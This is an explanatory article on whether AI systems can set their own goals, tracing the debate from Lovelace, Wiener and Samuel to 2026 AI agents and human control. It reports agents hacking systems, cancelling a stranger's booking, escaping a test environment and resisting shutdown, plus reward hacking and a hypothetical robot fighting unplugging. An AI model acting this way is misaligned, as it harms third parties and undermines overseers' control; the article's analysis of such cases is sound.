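# Can AI systems decide their own goals? The dispute over machine autonomy and human control

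## What the dispute is about

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI system can decide its own goals, and about how much it would matter if one did. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, argued over it in the journal *Science* as early as 1960. The disagreement became a practical matter with the spread of *AI agents*, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and so take many steps towards a task by themselves. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into computer systems that nobody had sent them to, and much of the press wrote that the agents had "gone rogue".

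Some people in the dispute argue that AI systems that decide their own goals are dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked at a conference in November 2026 how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, and said that serious losses of control were already happening. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh, quoted in Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, says the worry is that a machine that devises its own objective is unlikely to come up with one that suits us. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts, makes the narrower claim that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience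 are accumulating. That warning would apply whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

The other claim is that such behaviour is only what computers do once somebody has set them running. In *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) writes, "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." He argues that a program that designs a course of action and writes the code for it is still carrying out human instructions, and that its failures are engineering problems. Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, holds that AI always has a goal that people directed or trained it towards, according to Georgia Tech, his university. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, goes further, saying that AI can neither think for itself nor act independently.

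These claims do not directly contradict each other. Someone could accept everything Lewis writes and still worry, because a system can carry out an instruction in a way its owner would have forbidden. Russell's worry does not depend on believing that a machine wants anything. Part of the trouble is that people use the phrase "decides its own goals" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "deciding its own goals"

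A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change. A thermostat that brings a room back to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window has a goal in this sense, which doesn't imply consciousness. Some writers want to reserve such words for living things. The Internet Governance Project, for example, argues that "having a preference" makes sense only for organisms. These writers can accept this definition of "goal" without giving up their position, because it describes what a machine does and leaves open whether the machine cares about anything.

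People who call an AI system autonomous often mean only that nobody dictates its steps. *Operational autonomy* is carrying out a task without human intervention while it runs, choosing actions in response to circumstances. Uppsala University (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes its passenger to the destination with nobody steering or braking. Few people deny that machines do this, though some dislike the word. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) proposes calling such machines "independent" instead, because "autonomy" suggests the free will and moral self-government of a person, while a robot works within algorithms and programming that come from outside it. Higgins appears to deny even operational autonomy when he says that AI takes no independent actions, but he also reports that OpenAI's agents got into Australian and American government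 databases in ways OpenAI did not predict, which is enough to meet the definition.

A second meaning concerns intermediate aims. An *instrumental goal* is one a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, and a *final goal* is one it pursues for its own sake. In The New Indian Express, K Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of the firm Aganitha AI, describes a machine that has to clean a house and may enter only by the front door, which is locked. An older system stops. A more capable one looks for a spare key, and a still more capable one may try some other way in. Finding the key is an instrumental goal that the machine chose. Cleaning the house is still its final goal, set by the owner, even if the machine breaks the owner's rule and climbs through a window.

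Then there is the possibility that the final goal itself came from no one. A *specified goal* is a goal that a person wrote down, asked for or deliberately trained a system to have, and cleaning the house is specified. Suppose that the machine went on collecting keys on days when every door stood open, and left the floors dirty to do it. Keys would have become a final goal for it. An *unspecified goal* is a final goal of this sort, which a system pursues although nobody wrote it, asked for it or meant to train it in. (On a day when the front door is locked, the key collector and the ordinary cleaner behave alike for a while, which is one reason why people argue about the evidence.)

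Even the key collector has not decided its peculiar goal in the sense that interests philosophers, because it never considered whether to have it. *Full autonomy* is the capacity to decide one's own final goal, which is what philosophers since Kant have mostly meant by autonomy. Uppsala University describes the human version as the ability to examine one's final goals in life and revise them if new knowledge about the world gives one reason to.

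### Control is a separate question

*Human control* is people's ability to set a system's goal, and to correct or stop the system when it does something else. A system can be beyond human control without having a will of its own. The Internet Governance Project cites a UN report on drones in Libya's civil war that were programmed to attack targets without needing a data connection to their operator. Such a drone has operational autonomy and a goal that people specified, but nobody can call it back if the connection is missing. The key collector is the reverse case if it has a working off switch, because nobody gave it its goal but its owner can turn it off.

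According to Hindustan Times, the UN's scientific panel describes "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This description covers what people can do to the system but doesn't address where its goal came from.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely define control, and propose a wider definition that starts from the person instead of the machine. Control is the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. They think it requires four things. A traveller who hands a booking to an AI agent, for example, must be able to set her destination and change it. She needs a working *control loop*, a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that she notices a wrong booking and acts on it. She needs *requisite variety*, meaning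 enough capacity to deal with obstacles such as a sold-out flight. And the agent's goals have to match hers closely enough.

On this account, an off switch does little to keep the traveller in control. If she learns at the airport that the agent booked the wrong city, she has lost control of her trip even though the switch still works. The agent need not have gained any control, since Chin and colleagues hold that disruption alone can make people lose theirs. They also treat control as relative to who has it and at what level, so the airline may have full control of a booking that the traveller no longer controls.

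### What people write and what nobody writes

Much of the dispute is about how these systems come to behave as they do. The simplest case is a program that a person wrote by hand. A thermostat's program can fit in two lines, one that switches the heating on below 19.5 degrees and one that switches it off above 20.5. Somebody chose both numbers, and anyone who reads them can see the goal.

A hand-written chess engine is longer, but people wrote all of it: the rules of the game, a formula that scores a position (adding points for a rook, for example, and subtracting them for an exposed king), and a search that tries each legal move and the possible replies, down to some depth. The engine plays the move whose worst outcome scores best. Nobody writes the moves themselves, so the programmer may regularly lose to the engine and be unable to predict its next move, even though every move follows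 from code she wrote.

A trained model comes about differently. Programmers write a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, of which a big language model has billions. They choose the data, and they write a *training signal*, a rule that scores what the model produces. A computer then adjusts the parameters again and again in the direction that improves the score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

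Here $\theta$ is all the parameters together, and the *loss*, $L(\theta)$, measures how badly the model did with them. $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The minus sign moves the parameters in the opposite direction, to reduce the loss.

Language models go through two main kinds of training. The UN panel describes *pre-training* as learning from human cultural traces (texts, images and code). With text, the model guesses the next word, and the loss for that guess is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts something, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes attempts with a high score, or *reward*, more likely. In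 both kinds of training, people write the rule for adjusting the parameters but don't choose the resulting values themselves. The parameters contain no written instruction such as "book the cheapest flight", so developers find out what a model has learned largely by testing it.

One of two things that can go wrong here is *misspecification*, a gap between the goal people stated or rewarded and the outcome they wanted. Mueller's example, in Georgia Tech's summary, is a boat-racing video game in which an AI found that it could collect more points by circling the course than by winning the race. The AI was rewarded for points, but people wanted it to win.

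*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. It can happen even when the reward is right. For example, a developer might reward a booking model for choosing the cheapest flight, but on every practice trip the cheapest flight happens to leave at dawn. A model that has learned to choose the earliest flight earns the same reward as one that has learned to choose the cheapest, so the training signal does not distinguish between them. If the "earliest" model is then used in a week when dawn flights are expensive, it will still reliably book them.

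An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary hand-written program around it. When a user types a *prompt*, a request in plain language, for a trip from Hyderabad to Bengaluru on Friday, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The surrounding program assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt and a description of each tool, such as a flight search or a payment form.
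2. The model continues that text. Its continuation may be an answer, or it may be a request to use a tool, with the details filled in.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer, the program reaches a limit on steps or money, or somebody stops it.

Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who teaches software engineering at IIIT Hyderabad, tells The New Indian Express that combining language models with tool calls and memory moves AI from predicting text to performing actions. An older system could list flights, but an agent can also compare them, pick one and book it.

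People wrote the prompt, the loop, the tools and the permissions, but the model generated the plan and the particular tool calls. If the payment form requires a code sent to the user's email, the model generates the step of opening the mailbox, even though no one's instructions included it. In Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Rowan Howard-Jones, one of a group of researchers who tracked a fleet of agents in China, gives a starker example of what should not happen, in which a person asks an agent for her bank balance but forgets to supply her login, and the agent hacks into the bank.

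Both sides can accept this account of how AI systems work. They disagree about whether the parts nobody wrote still count as instructions from people.

### Five questions, four systems

The table puts the four meanings and the question of control to four cases. The chess engine is the hand-written one.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | AI agent told to book a trip | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
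| Does it act without step-by-step instructions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it choose instrumental goals? | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Does it pursue an unspecified goal? | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Does it choose or revise its final goal? | No | No | Not today; disputed for later machines | Usually yes; disputed |
| Can people correct or stop it? | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partly |

The first "yes" for the thermostat requires only that it have two actions to choose from. The philosopher Wheeler mentions a similar device, the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, as an example of control in a machine. He takes self-governance to be control over oneself or over some part of one's activity. If that is right, an engine that holds its own speed has a little autonomy.

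Whether a chess engine chooses instrumental goals depends on what counts as choosing. An engine that gives up its queen to force mate three moves later has only compared scores, and will compare them afresh on the next move, even though it seems to have adopted the sacrifice as a step towards winning.

*Much Ado About Autonomy*, an essay on agents, argues that an agent's activity originates in the prompt and that only a human can define its goal. By that argument, nothing about the booking agent's final goal is unspecified. People who suspect otherwise point to the agent's training, which happened before anyone typed a prompt. A single booking cannot settle the disagreement, because an agent whose final goal was to please whoever reads its answer would buy the same ticket.

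Hardly anyone claims that a booking agent today evaluates its final goal and replaces it, so the dispute over final goals concerns later machines. The Internet Governance Project says that stored-program computers will never have purposes. Some philosophers think that a machine with a general understanding of itself and the world might well change its final goal.

The employee seems to be the easy case. She has final goals that her employer never gave her, and she may decide that money matters less to her than she had thought, and leave. A sceptic can reply that she always wanted contentment and has found a better way to get it, so only her instrumental goals have changed. Her employer has only partial control over her, because a manager can instruct, retrain or dismiss her but cannot edit her motives.

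On control over the agent, Mueller argues that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong, and that an AI would need its own robots, power source and infrastructure before people lost control of it. The UN panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The person booking a trip can normally close the program, but that does not undo a ticket purchase the agent has already made.

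### Where the positions part

Some participants hold that a computer does only what people put into it, so every surprise traces back to a programmer, a trainer or a user. Samuel took this view in 1960, and Lewis takes it now. A related argument is that the fear of machine autonomy is contradictory, because it seems to involve imagining a machine that is both bound to its goal like a tool and free like a person.

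Others disagree with both and think that a goal given by humans is enough to make a system hard to steer. The Mint columnist takes this view, concluding from the case of the Chinese agents that an AI system needs no bad motive to cause chaos and may need only a goal. Those agents had probed a map service's protected systems to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Some researchers add that training can produce goals no one specified, for example through goal misgeneralisation. Whether any machine could have full autonomy is a further question, debated mostly by philosophers, and people on either side of the safety debate answer it differently.

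The positions cannot be divided into two camps by the words people use. A scholar of technology law, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), insists that only humans go rogue. The scholar also warns that software with a fixed objective will pursue every option nobody has ruled out, and adds that computer scientists have known this for decades. Lewis would welcome the point about the word "rogue", and Wiener's followers would welcome the warning.

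The participants disagree about where a system's goals come from when nobody wrote its parameters, whether more autonomy leaves people with less control, what the behaviour of agents in 2025 and 2026 shows, and who is responsible for that behaviour. Lewis says talk of rogue AI moves liability from the coder to the machine, and Higgins says it lets companies like OpenAI escape responsibility. The Mint columnist shares some of that concern about language but takes the incidents as a warning, and wants AI companies to spend more on finding out and disclosing what their agents are doing.

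## The view that a running computer only does what people put into it

Lewis's line about machines having instructions and no intent is part of an argument older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

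Her remark conflates a claim about novelty with a claim about knowledge. A programmer may know how to order a computer to print the first hundred prime numbers without knowing that the last of them is 541. The programmer put 541 into the machine in the sense that the program alone determined the answer, but did so without knowing the number beforehand. Much of the later dispute depends on whether people take "putting something in" to require that knowledge.

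Alan Turing replied to several forms of Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He answered the claim that a machine never does anything really new by suggesting that people may not either, since work that seems original may have grown from what someone was taught. He also rejected the claim that machines can never surprise us, saying that they frequently surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, mistakenly, that a mind that takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at once.

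Turing's point about surprise is weak, because a defender of Lovelace can reply that he was surprised only because he did not know something that the program and the data had already settled. His proposal at the end of the paper is harder to answer. He suggested building a machine as simple as a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments, and he remarked that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. The maker of such a machine needs to know how to order it to learn, but not how to order it to do what it eventually does.

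### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular saying that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone into it. People drew from it the comforting conclusion that a man-made machine always stays open to human interference and to a change of policy. Wiener wanted them to reject this whole attitude. His main example was Samuel's program at IBM, which learned to play draughts.

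As Wiener describes such programs, they score each possible move by adding up a number of factors, each with a weight:

$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

The factors $f$ are quantities such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and the weights $w$ set how much each one counts. The simplest programs never change their weights. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the games it won better than the games it lost, and then plays with those weights.

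Suppose that one move wins a piece but leaves the machine four fewer moves to choose from, while a quiet move changes neither count. If a piece has a weight of 5 and each available move has a weight of 1, the capture scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the quiet move scores 0, so the machine captures. If learning then lowers the weight of a piece to 3, the capture scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the machine declines it. A person chose the factors and wrote the rule for revising the weights, but nobody chose the new weight of 3.

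According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, programs like this could beat the person who programmed them, and so they escaped the "completely effective control" of their maker. He conceded that people may well be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they build. But he worried that they might understand it only after the machine had finished, too late to prevent a disaster.

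Norbert Wiener compared the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are, so he falls over. Similarly, an owner may have a working off switch but not know in time that he should use it. In one example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a learning machine trained on war games wins on points while the country is destroyed, because the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

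Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves its central passage, which responds to the tales of genies and wishes that Wiener had used as illustrations. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, it puts out only what has been put in. The intentions it seems to show are ones the programmer stated in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer specified. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise believes in magic, or believes that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

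Samuel's subsidiary intentions are what writers on AI now call instrumental goals. His view therefore allows that a machine could arrive at aims nobody had listed, but he denied that those aims were the machine's own.

Wiener and Samuel were partly answering different questions, because Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he programmed it to do. Wiener had even made Samuel's point himself, in an older paper that Samuel (1981) commented on for a mathematician named Masani. Samuel quoted with approval its claim that the machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He explained that Wiener was not worried about computers in 1952 because he expected them to remain far simpler than brains. Samuel admitted that by 1981 computers were no longer so far behind, but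 he thought the conclusion still held. He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But someone can believe that all the failings are human and still think, as Wiener did in 1960, that a fast machine leaves less time to correct them.

### What makes a program autonomous

Deborah Johnson, of the University of Virginia, and Mario Verdicchio, of the University of Bergamo, give the most careful modern version of Samuel's position in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). The paper begins with the word "autonomy", which they think misleads the public into imagining something like a free person. They observe that all computers are automatic and ask why people call some of them autonomous.

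Defining autonomy as running without human intervention is too weak. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs from beginning to end without anybody touching it, so it would count as autonomous, and so would nearly every program that ever finished running. But the programmer settled each step of the execution when she wrote the code.

Next they imagine a software agent that buys shares in the best company on a market. Its code contains all the criteria for "best", but two companies may tie. One version of the agent then messages its user and buys whichever company the user names. Another version breaks the tie by itself. It might take the first name in alphabetical order, or the older company, or it might draw a random number from 0 to 9 and buy the first company on 0 to 4 and the second on 5 to 9. In both versions, what the agent buys depends on data it receives while running,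 but only the second version breaks the tie without the user.

Johnson and Verdicchio therefore define an artefact as autonomous to the extent that conditions in its environment, without human intervention, determine what it does at *run time*, meaning while the program is running. This is operational autonomy treated as a matter of degree, which they illustrate with a device for watering a garden. If the device works on a timer, its owners must switch it off after heavy rain and start it by hand in a drought. With a humidity sensor, it does both jobs itself. With wheels and arms as well, it could go round all the gardens in the neighbourhood, checking the soil and turning on taps. Each step requires less of the owners and lets the device do more, and Johnson and Verdicchio mean nothing more than this by an increase in autonomy.

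More autonomous machines are usually less predictable, but people who hold this view see nothing mysterious in that. The owners of a roaming robot can't say which garden it is in if they have stopped watching it. Someone who doesn't know the state of the market can't say which shares a trading agent will buy. A random number generator may compute its output from the computer's clock, so even its designer can't predict the number without knowing to the millisecond when it started. Other generators send light through a half-mirror and record which way each photon goes, which nobody can predict at all. They say the unpredictability in every case comes from something people don't know, and so doesn't show that the machine is acting independently of its program.

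They also argue that people can be sure of a great deal about an unpredictable machine. The designer chose its sensors, which determine what kinds of events can influence it. Its moving parts, and the operations in its code that drive them, limit how it can respond. People can't predict the path a Roomba robot vacuum will take across a floor, but they know it won't climb the wall. Nor will it ever compute the square root of 2 if its code contains no operation for doing so.

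Johnson and Verdicchio say that this remains true when the machine learns. They imagine a future Roomba with a camera, which gradually learns to leave pieces of Lego on the floor because its owner scolds it for swallowing them. Its behaviour is new but stays within the limits of its program and hardware. They also cite a real case, the Twitter bot that Microsoft took offline after it learned racial slurs from other users. Its tweets were unexpected, but it kept tweeting and did not learn an unrelated task such as using internet banking.

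### The chess robot and the people who built it

Johnson and Verdicchio mainly criticize the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would fight off anybody who tried to unplug it, since it cannot play while unplugged. Their first objection is that "self-protection" is a metaphor when people apply it to a robot, and they think Omohundro forgets this. In present machines, something like self-protection would have to come about through instructions that people supplied.

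A chess robot needs to move pieces on a board. To kill somebody, it would need sensors that track a human body, something like an arm that can hold a knife, and software that connects the two. In *AI Anxiety*, a companion paper, Johnson and Verdicchio ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" They argue that neither the robot nor its goal came into existence by itself. A programmer or another machine supplied the goal, and if it was a machine, the chain of designers behind it eventually leads back to a human. They consider it belief in magic to suppose that a machine could act without a command in its software and a part to carry it out. Samuel had said the same 57 years earlier.

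The equipment argument is good against a robot arm bolted beside a chessboard. Johnson and Verdicchio also quote the rest of Omohundro's story, in which the robot breaks into computers and robs banks to get money and computing power, but their answer deals almost entirely with the killing. The equipment argument is weaker against these other acts, because a machine needs no arm for them, only a network connection and the ability to write code.

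*AI Anxiety* calls the underlying error *sociotechnical blindness*, meaning a failure to see all the people and decisions that an AI system requires. A trading program by itself is lines of code. It has effects because it is part of a stock exchange, where people install it, keep it running and treat its output as a purchase. The paper compares a story in which future machines manage without humans to one in which trading bots keep a global stock exchange going after the companies have closed and nobody wants money any more.

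This is a useful corrective to talk of AI as something that simply arrives. The futures that people fear can happen only if somebody decides what research to pay for, what to connect to what, and when to stop testing. But an account that leaves out these people can still be right about what the machine will do. Omohundro could describe the designers who gave the robot its goal, and his prediction about unplugging it would stay the same.

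### The view in 2026

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a similar argument in a lecture at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, she calls the idea of robots that proactively determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". Her present-day example is the chatbot companion. It is built on a model that developers derived from human culture. On top of that are guardrails, which people designed and trained to suppress bad outputs, and then a store of memories about the user. She describes the result, multiplied across two billion users and their memories, as "by no means autonomous".

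She also cites a small 2024 study in which people watched a humanoid robot, some with an aid that made its workings visible. Those with the aid understood the robot better and saw it as less autonomous and more under human control. This fits Johnson and Verdicchio's suggestion that autonomy is partly a name for what onlookers don't know. However, Bryson labels the results as a pilot, and the study measured how autonomous the robot seemed. It could not measure how much the robot determined at run time, which was presumably the same with or without the aid.

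Other statements from 2026, like the essay *The 'War Games' Problem*, combine this view with alarm. Kanneganti, the technology officer with the locked house, tells The New Indian Express that nobody needs to imagine a machine with evil intentions, because it "will follow our directions faithfully". He presents this as the danger. Lewis treats the same fact as a reason for calm, so the fact alone doesn't establish whether people should be calm.

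### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument as a list, but most of them seem to rely on something like this:

1. Each step that a running computer takes follows from its program and its input.
2. People made both the program and the input.
3. So every aim the computer pursues traces back to a human choice.
4. So the only thing left to fear is human negligence, or human malice.

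Samuel stops at the third step, and the argument becomes relevant to policy at the fourth. Each step has something in its favour, but each is weaker than the one before.

### Whether each step follows from program and input

Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that a computer can compare and judge, but that its conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". AI agents might look like an exception. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that agents built on language models are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs.

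The trading agent with its random tie-break shows why this is no real exception. The program around a language model usually picks the next word by a random draw, weighted by the model's probabilities. If $r$ stands for the random draws, then

$$\text{output} = f(\text{program}, \text{input}, r)$$

and whoever counts $r$ as part of the input gets the first premise back. (Small rounding differences between computers complicate this slightly, but they are hardly what anybody means by a machine with its own goals.)

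A computer does only what it is programmed to do, but the same may be true of a brain. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) quotes a well-known but unnamed researcher who calls this claim about computers "intuitively obvious, indubitably true", but says that none of the usual conclusions follow from it. He argues that humans also think and create because of a program, which biology provides and experience modifies. A computer that could do these things would have a program that examined its own performance, diagnosed its failures and changed itself. The person who wrote the general method could not foresee where it would lead after millions of operations.

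Samuel anticipated the comparison with people, which is why he said that his opponents must believe either in magic or in a mechanical human will. He evidently expected nobody to choose the second, but many philosophers hold something close to it. They think that each event in a brain follows from earlier physical events, and that people still have aims and make choices. If they are right, showing that a system's steps follow from its program and input doesn't show that the system has no aims of its own.

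Johnson and Verdicchio have a better answer than Samuel's. They note that nobody has proved or refuted computationalism, the theory that human mental processes are computations, and they don't rest their case on it. Their answer is that somebody built the computer, gave it a task and put it to work, while no engineer wrote what goes on in a brain. That difference is real, but it is a difference in origin, so the argument now depends mainly on the second premise.

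### Whether people made both

Samuel could have pointed to each factor in his draughts program and said when he added it, but nobody can do this with the billions of parameters in a language model. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that people often describe training such models as more like steering an organism's growth than deliberately building something. He and his colleagues compare living with independent agents to domesticating animals.

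Bryson would resist the comparison. She says deep learning systems are engineered too, and that their success depended on good methods and mathematics as well as on faster hardware and more data. She is right that describing these systems as grown can obscure the engineers' role. Still, the engineers designed the procedure rather than the system it produced, much as a dog breeder works methodically and picks every pair of parents but doesn't directly specify how each dog turns out.

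The training data raise a different difficulty. Bryson describes the material that language models learn from as "random stuff people say on the Internet". Somebody who complained about a landlord on a forum in 2009 was not putting anything into a machine, and none of the people who wrote a billion such remarks chose what a model learned from them. People collectively made the data, but the argument depends on particular people having made choices about the machine.

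The premise is false for run-time input to the machines that Johnson and Verdicchio call autonomous. They define an autonomous artefact as one that responds to conditions its designers did not settle in advance. The garden robot, for example, measures rain, which no person supplies. Their point about sensors helps them here, because the designer chose to measure only humidity, so only humidity can make a difference. The strength of that point depends on the sensor. A humidity reading is a single number, but an AI agent that reads web pages takes in text, which can describe or suggest almost anything, including a course of action that a stranger would like the agent to follow.

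The defenders could make the premise true by restating it to say that people wrote the procedure that produced the program and chose the channels through which its input arrives. The restated premise rules out a machine that comes into being without people, which is the idea Johnson and Verdicchio mostly ridicule. Whether it also supports the third step depends on what "traces back" means.

### "Traces back to" and "was specified by"

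*AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a man who used an AI agent to book places at a gym. The agent found that the gym's software did not enforce the limits it displayed to human visitors, and booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled another person's reservation, which he had not told it to do.

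The cancellation traces back to human choices. The user asked to move up the list, a company built and sold the agent, and whoever wrote the gym's software left the limits unenforced. If any of these had been missing, the stranger would probably have kept her place. But none of these people specified that the agent should cancel her reservation. In a game of whispers, the last sentence also traces back to the first player, who may never have said anything like it. The third step of the argument sounds reassuring because it moves between what people caused and what they had in mind. Johnson and Verdicchio make the same move when they follow the chess robot's goal from machine to machine until they reach a designer.

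Samuel's best reply is the one he gave in 1960, which would treat moving up the list as the user's aim and cancelling a reservation as a subsidiary intention that the machine derived from it. On this account, the machine added a means without changing the end. This fairly describes the gym case and most others in which an agent does something outrageous to finish its task.

The argument is weak, though, where it requires subsidiary intentions to follow "rules specified by the programmer". Samuel had specified the rules for his program, which derived a move by searching ahead and adding up weighted factors, and he could print out the method. Nobody wrote down the rule by which the gym's agent got from "move me up the list" to "cancel somebody else". Training put whatever rule it followed into its parameters. Johnson and Verdicchio allow for this when they say that an instruction must get into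 a robot's memory either directly, from a programmer, or "indirectly by means of machine learning". The two sides now argue about this indirect route. If training can put in a rule for choosing means that nobody specified, the question is whether it can also put in a goal, and tracing the machine back to its makers does not answer that.

A stricter reply does not depend on people having specified what the agent does. It holds that the people who release an agent are responsible for the routes it finds, because they chose to release it knowing that it would find some they had not thought of, which is what they are selling. This may be right as a rule about responsibility, but it concedes Wiener's claim that the agent's behaviour can go well beyond anyone's intentions. CSIRO similarly says that adding rules against hacking or cancelling other people's bookings may help, but that people cannot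 predict every route a capable agent might discover.

### Whether only negligence is left to fear

Robert Fano, a computer scientist whom *Machines Smarter Than Men?* quotes alongside an interview with Wiener, gave a homely version of the last step. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. The comparison leaves out what a computer does while it runs. Johnson and Verdicchio are interested in the trading agent and the garden robot precisely because, unlike a knife, they act between one human decision and the next.

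Johnson and Verdicchio offer the Roomba in place of the knife. A careful designer can know the limits of a machine even if she can't predict its path, so if it does harm, somebody was careless about the limits. This argument is convincing for a vacuum cleaner, but it may not carry over to a system with general tools. Vaidhyanathan explains in The New Indian Express that a model can use tool calls to work with browsers, databases and coding environments. Someone who reads a Roomba's code can be certain that it won't compute the square root of 2, because the code contains no such operation. An agent that can write and run programs may have no such operation in its own code either, but if it needs the square root of 2, it will write three lines of code to compute it. Because the agent can run any program, people can no longer learn what it won't do by reading a list of what it can do.

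The same applies to the Twitter bot. It never learned to use internet banking because it could only produce tweets. An agent with a browser can reach a banking site like any other page, but a password keeps it out.

Johnson and Verdicchio can now fairly answer their question about the knife by saying that the developer gave the agent a browser and a coding environment, and could have withheld them. Vaidhyanathan recommends something similar under the name of bounded autonomy, in which an agent operates independently but people restrict what it can access, modify or execute. Without such restrictions, he says, an agent whose job is to cut the cost of a company's computers might find that shutting some of them down is an efficient solution. On this view, people still set the limits on what a machine can do, but they now do it through permissions rather than through wheels and arms.

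A missing arm limits a machine more reliably than a missing permission, however. A software error cannot make a Roomba fly, but it can let a program do something it was not permitted to do. *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that its makers had thought was sealed and reached the open internet. The agent stayed within the limits of its program and hardware in Johnson and Verdicchio's sense, as every system does by definition, but it went beyond the limits that people believed they had set. Public safety depends on those intended limits holding, which Johnson and Verdicchio's argument does not guarantee.

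A defender will say that a leaky test environment is a clear case of negligence, and may be right. But negligence means failing to take care that one could reasonably have taken, and Wiener argued that a fast enough machine can leave careful people without the information they need until too late. In some cases the defender can reply that nobody should have switched on a machine they could not follow. Then "negligence" includes building the machine at all, and the fourth step is no longer a reason to fear it less. The step bears only on whom to blame, which is a separate dispute about what some philosophers call a responsibility gap.

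Johnson and Verdicchio accept much of this themselves. At the end of *AI Anxiety* they write that people's decisions can lead to the adoption of "inadequately bounded AI", that such AI "can go out of human control", and that the promise of automation creates a strong temptation to be negligent. People may be able to turn the machines off, but they will lose more by doing so the more they have come to depend on them. Johnson and Verdicchio add that loss of control is already quite a real possibility for certain systems. They had called the fear of uncontrollable machines a misunderstanding, but they apply that judgment only to machines with wishes of their own. They want scrutiny of the people who decide what AI to build, what to connect it to, and when it has been tested enough.

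## The view that a dangerous AI with its own goals is a contradiction

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the idea of machines with wishes of their own because of how people build and program computers. Other writers reject it by reasoning about intelligence. They argue that the machine people fear is a contradiction and so could not exist. They give two quite different reasons, often in the same article. The first is that intelligence doesn't bring a will with it, so a more intelligent machine is no closer to wanting anything. The second is that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to notice that its goal was absurd.

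Either of these arguments could be right, but they are hard to reconcile. If intelligence is separate from will, a machine's goals must come from something other than its intelligence, so there is no obvious reason to expect a very intelligent machine to have sensible goals. Expecting sensible goals because the machine is intelligent assumes that goals depend on intelligence after all.

### Intelligence without a will

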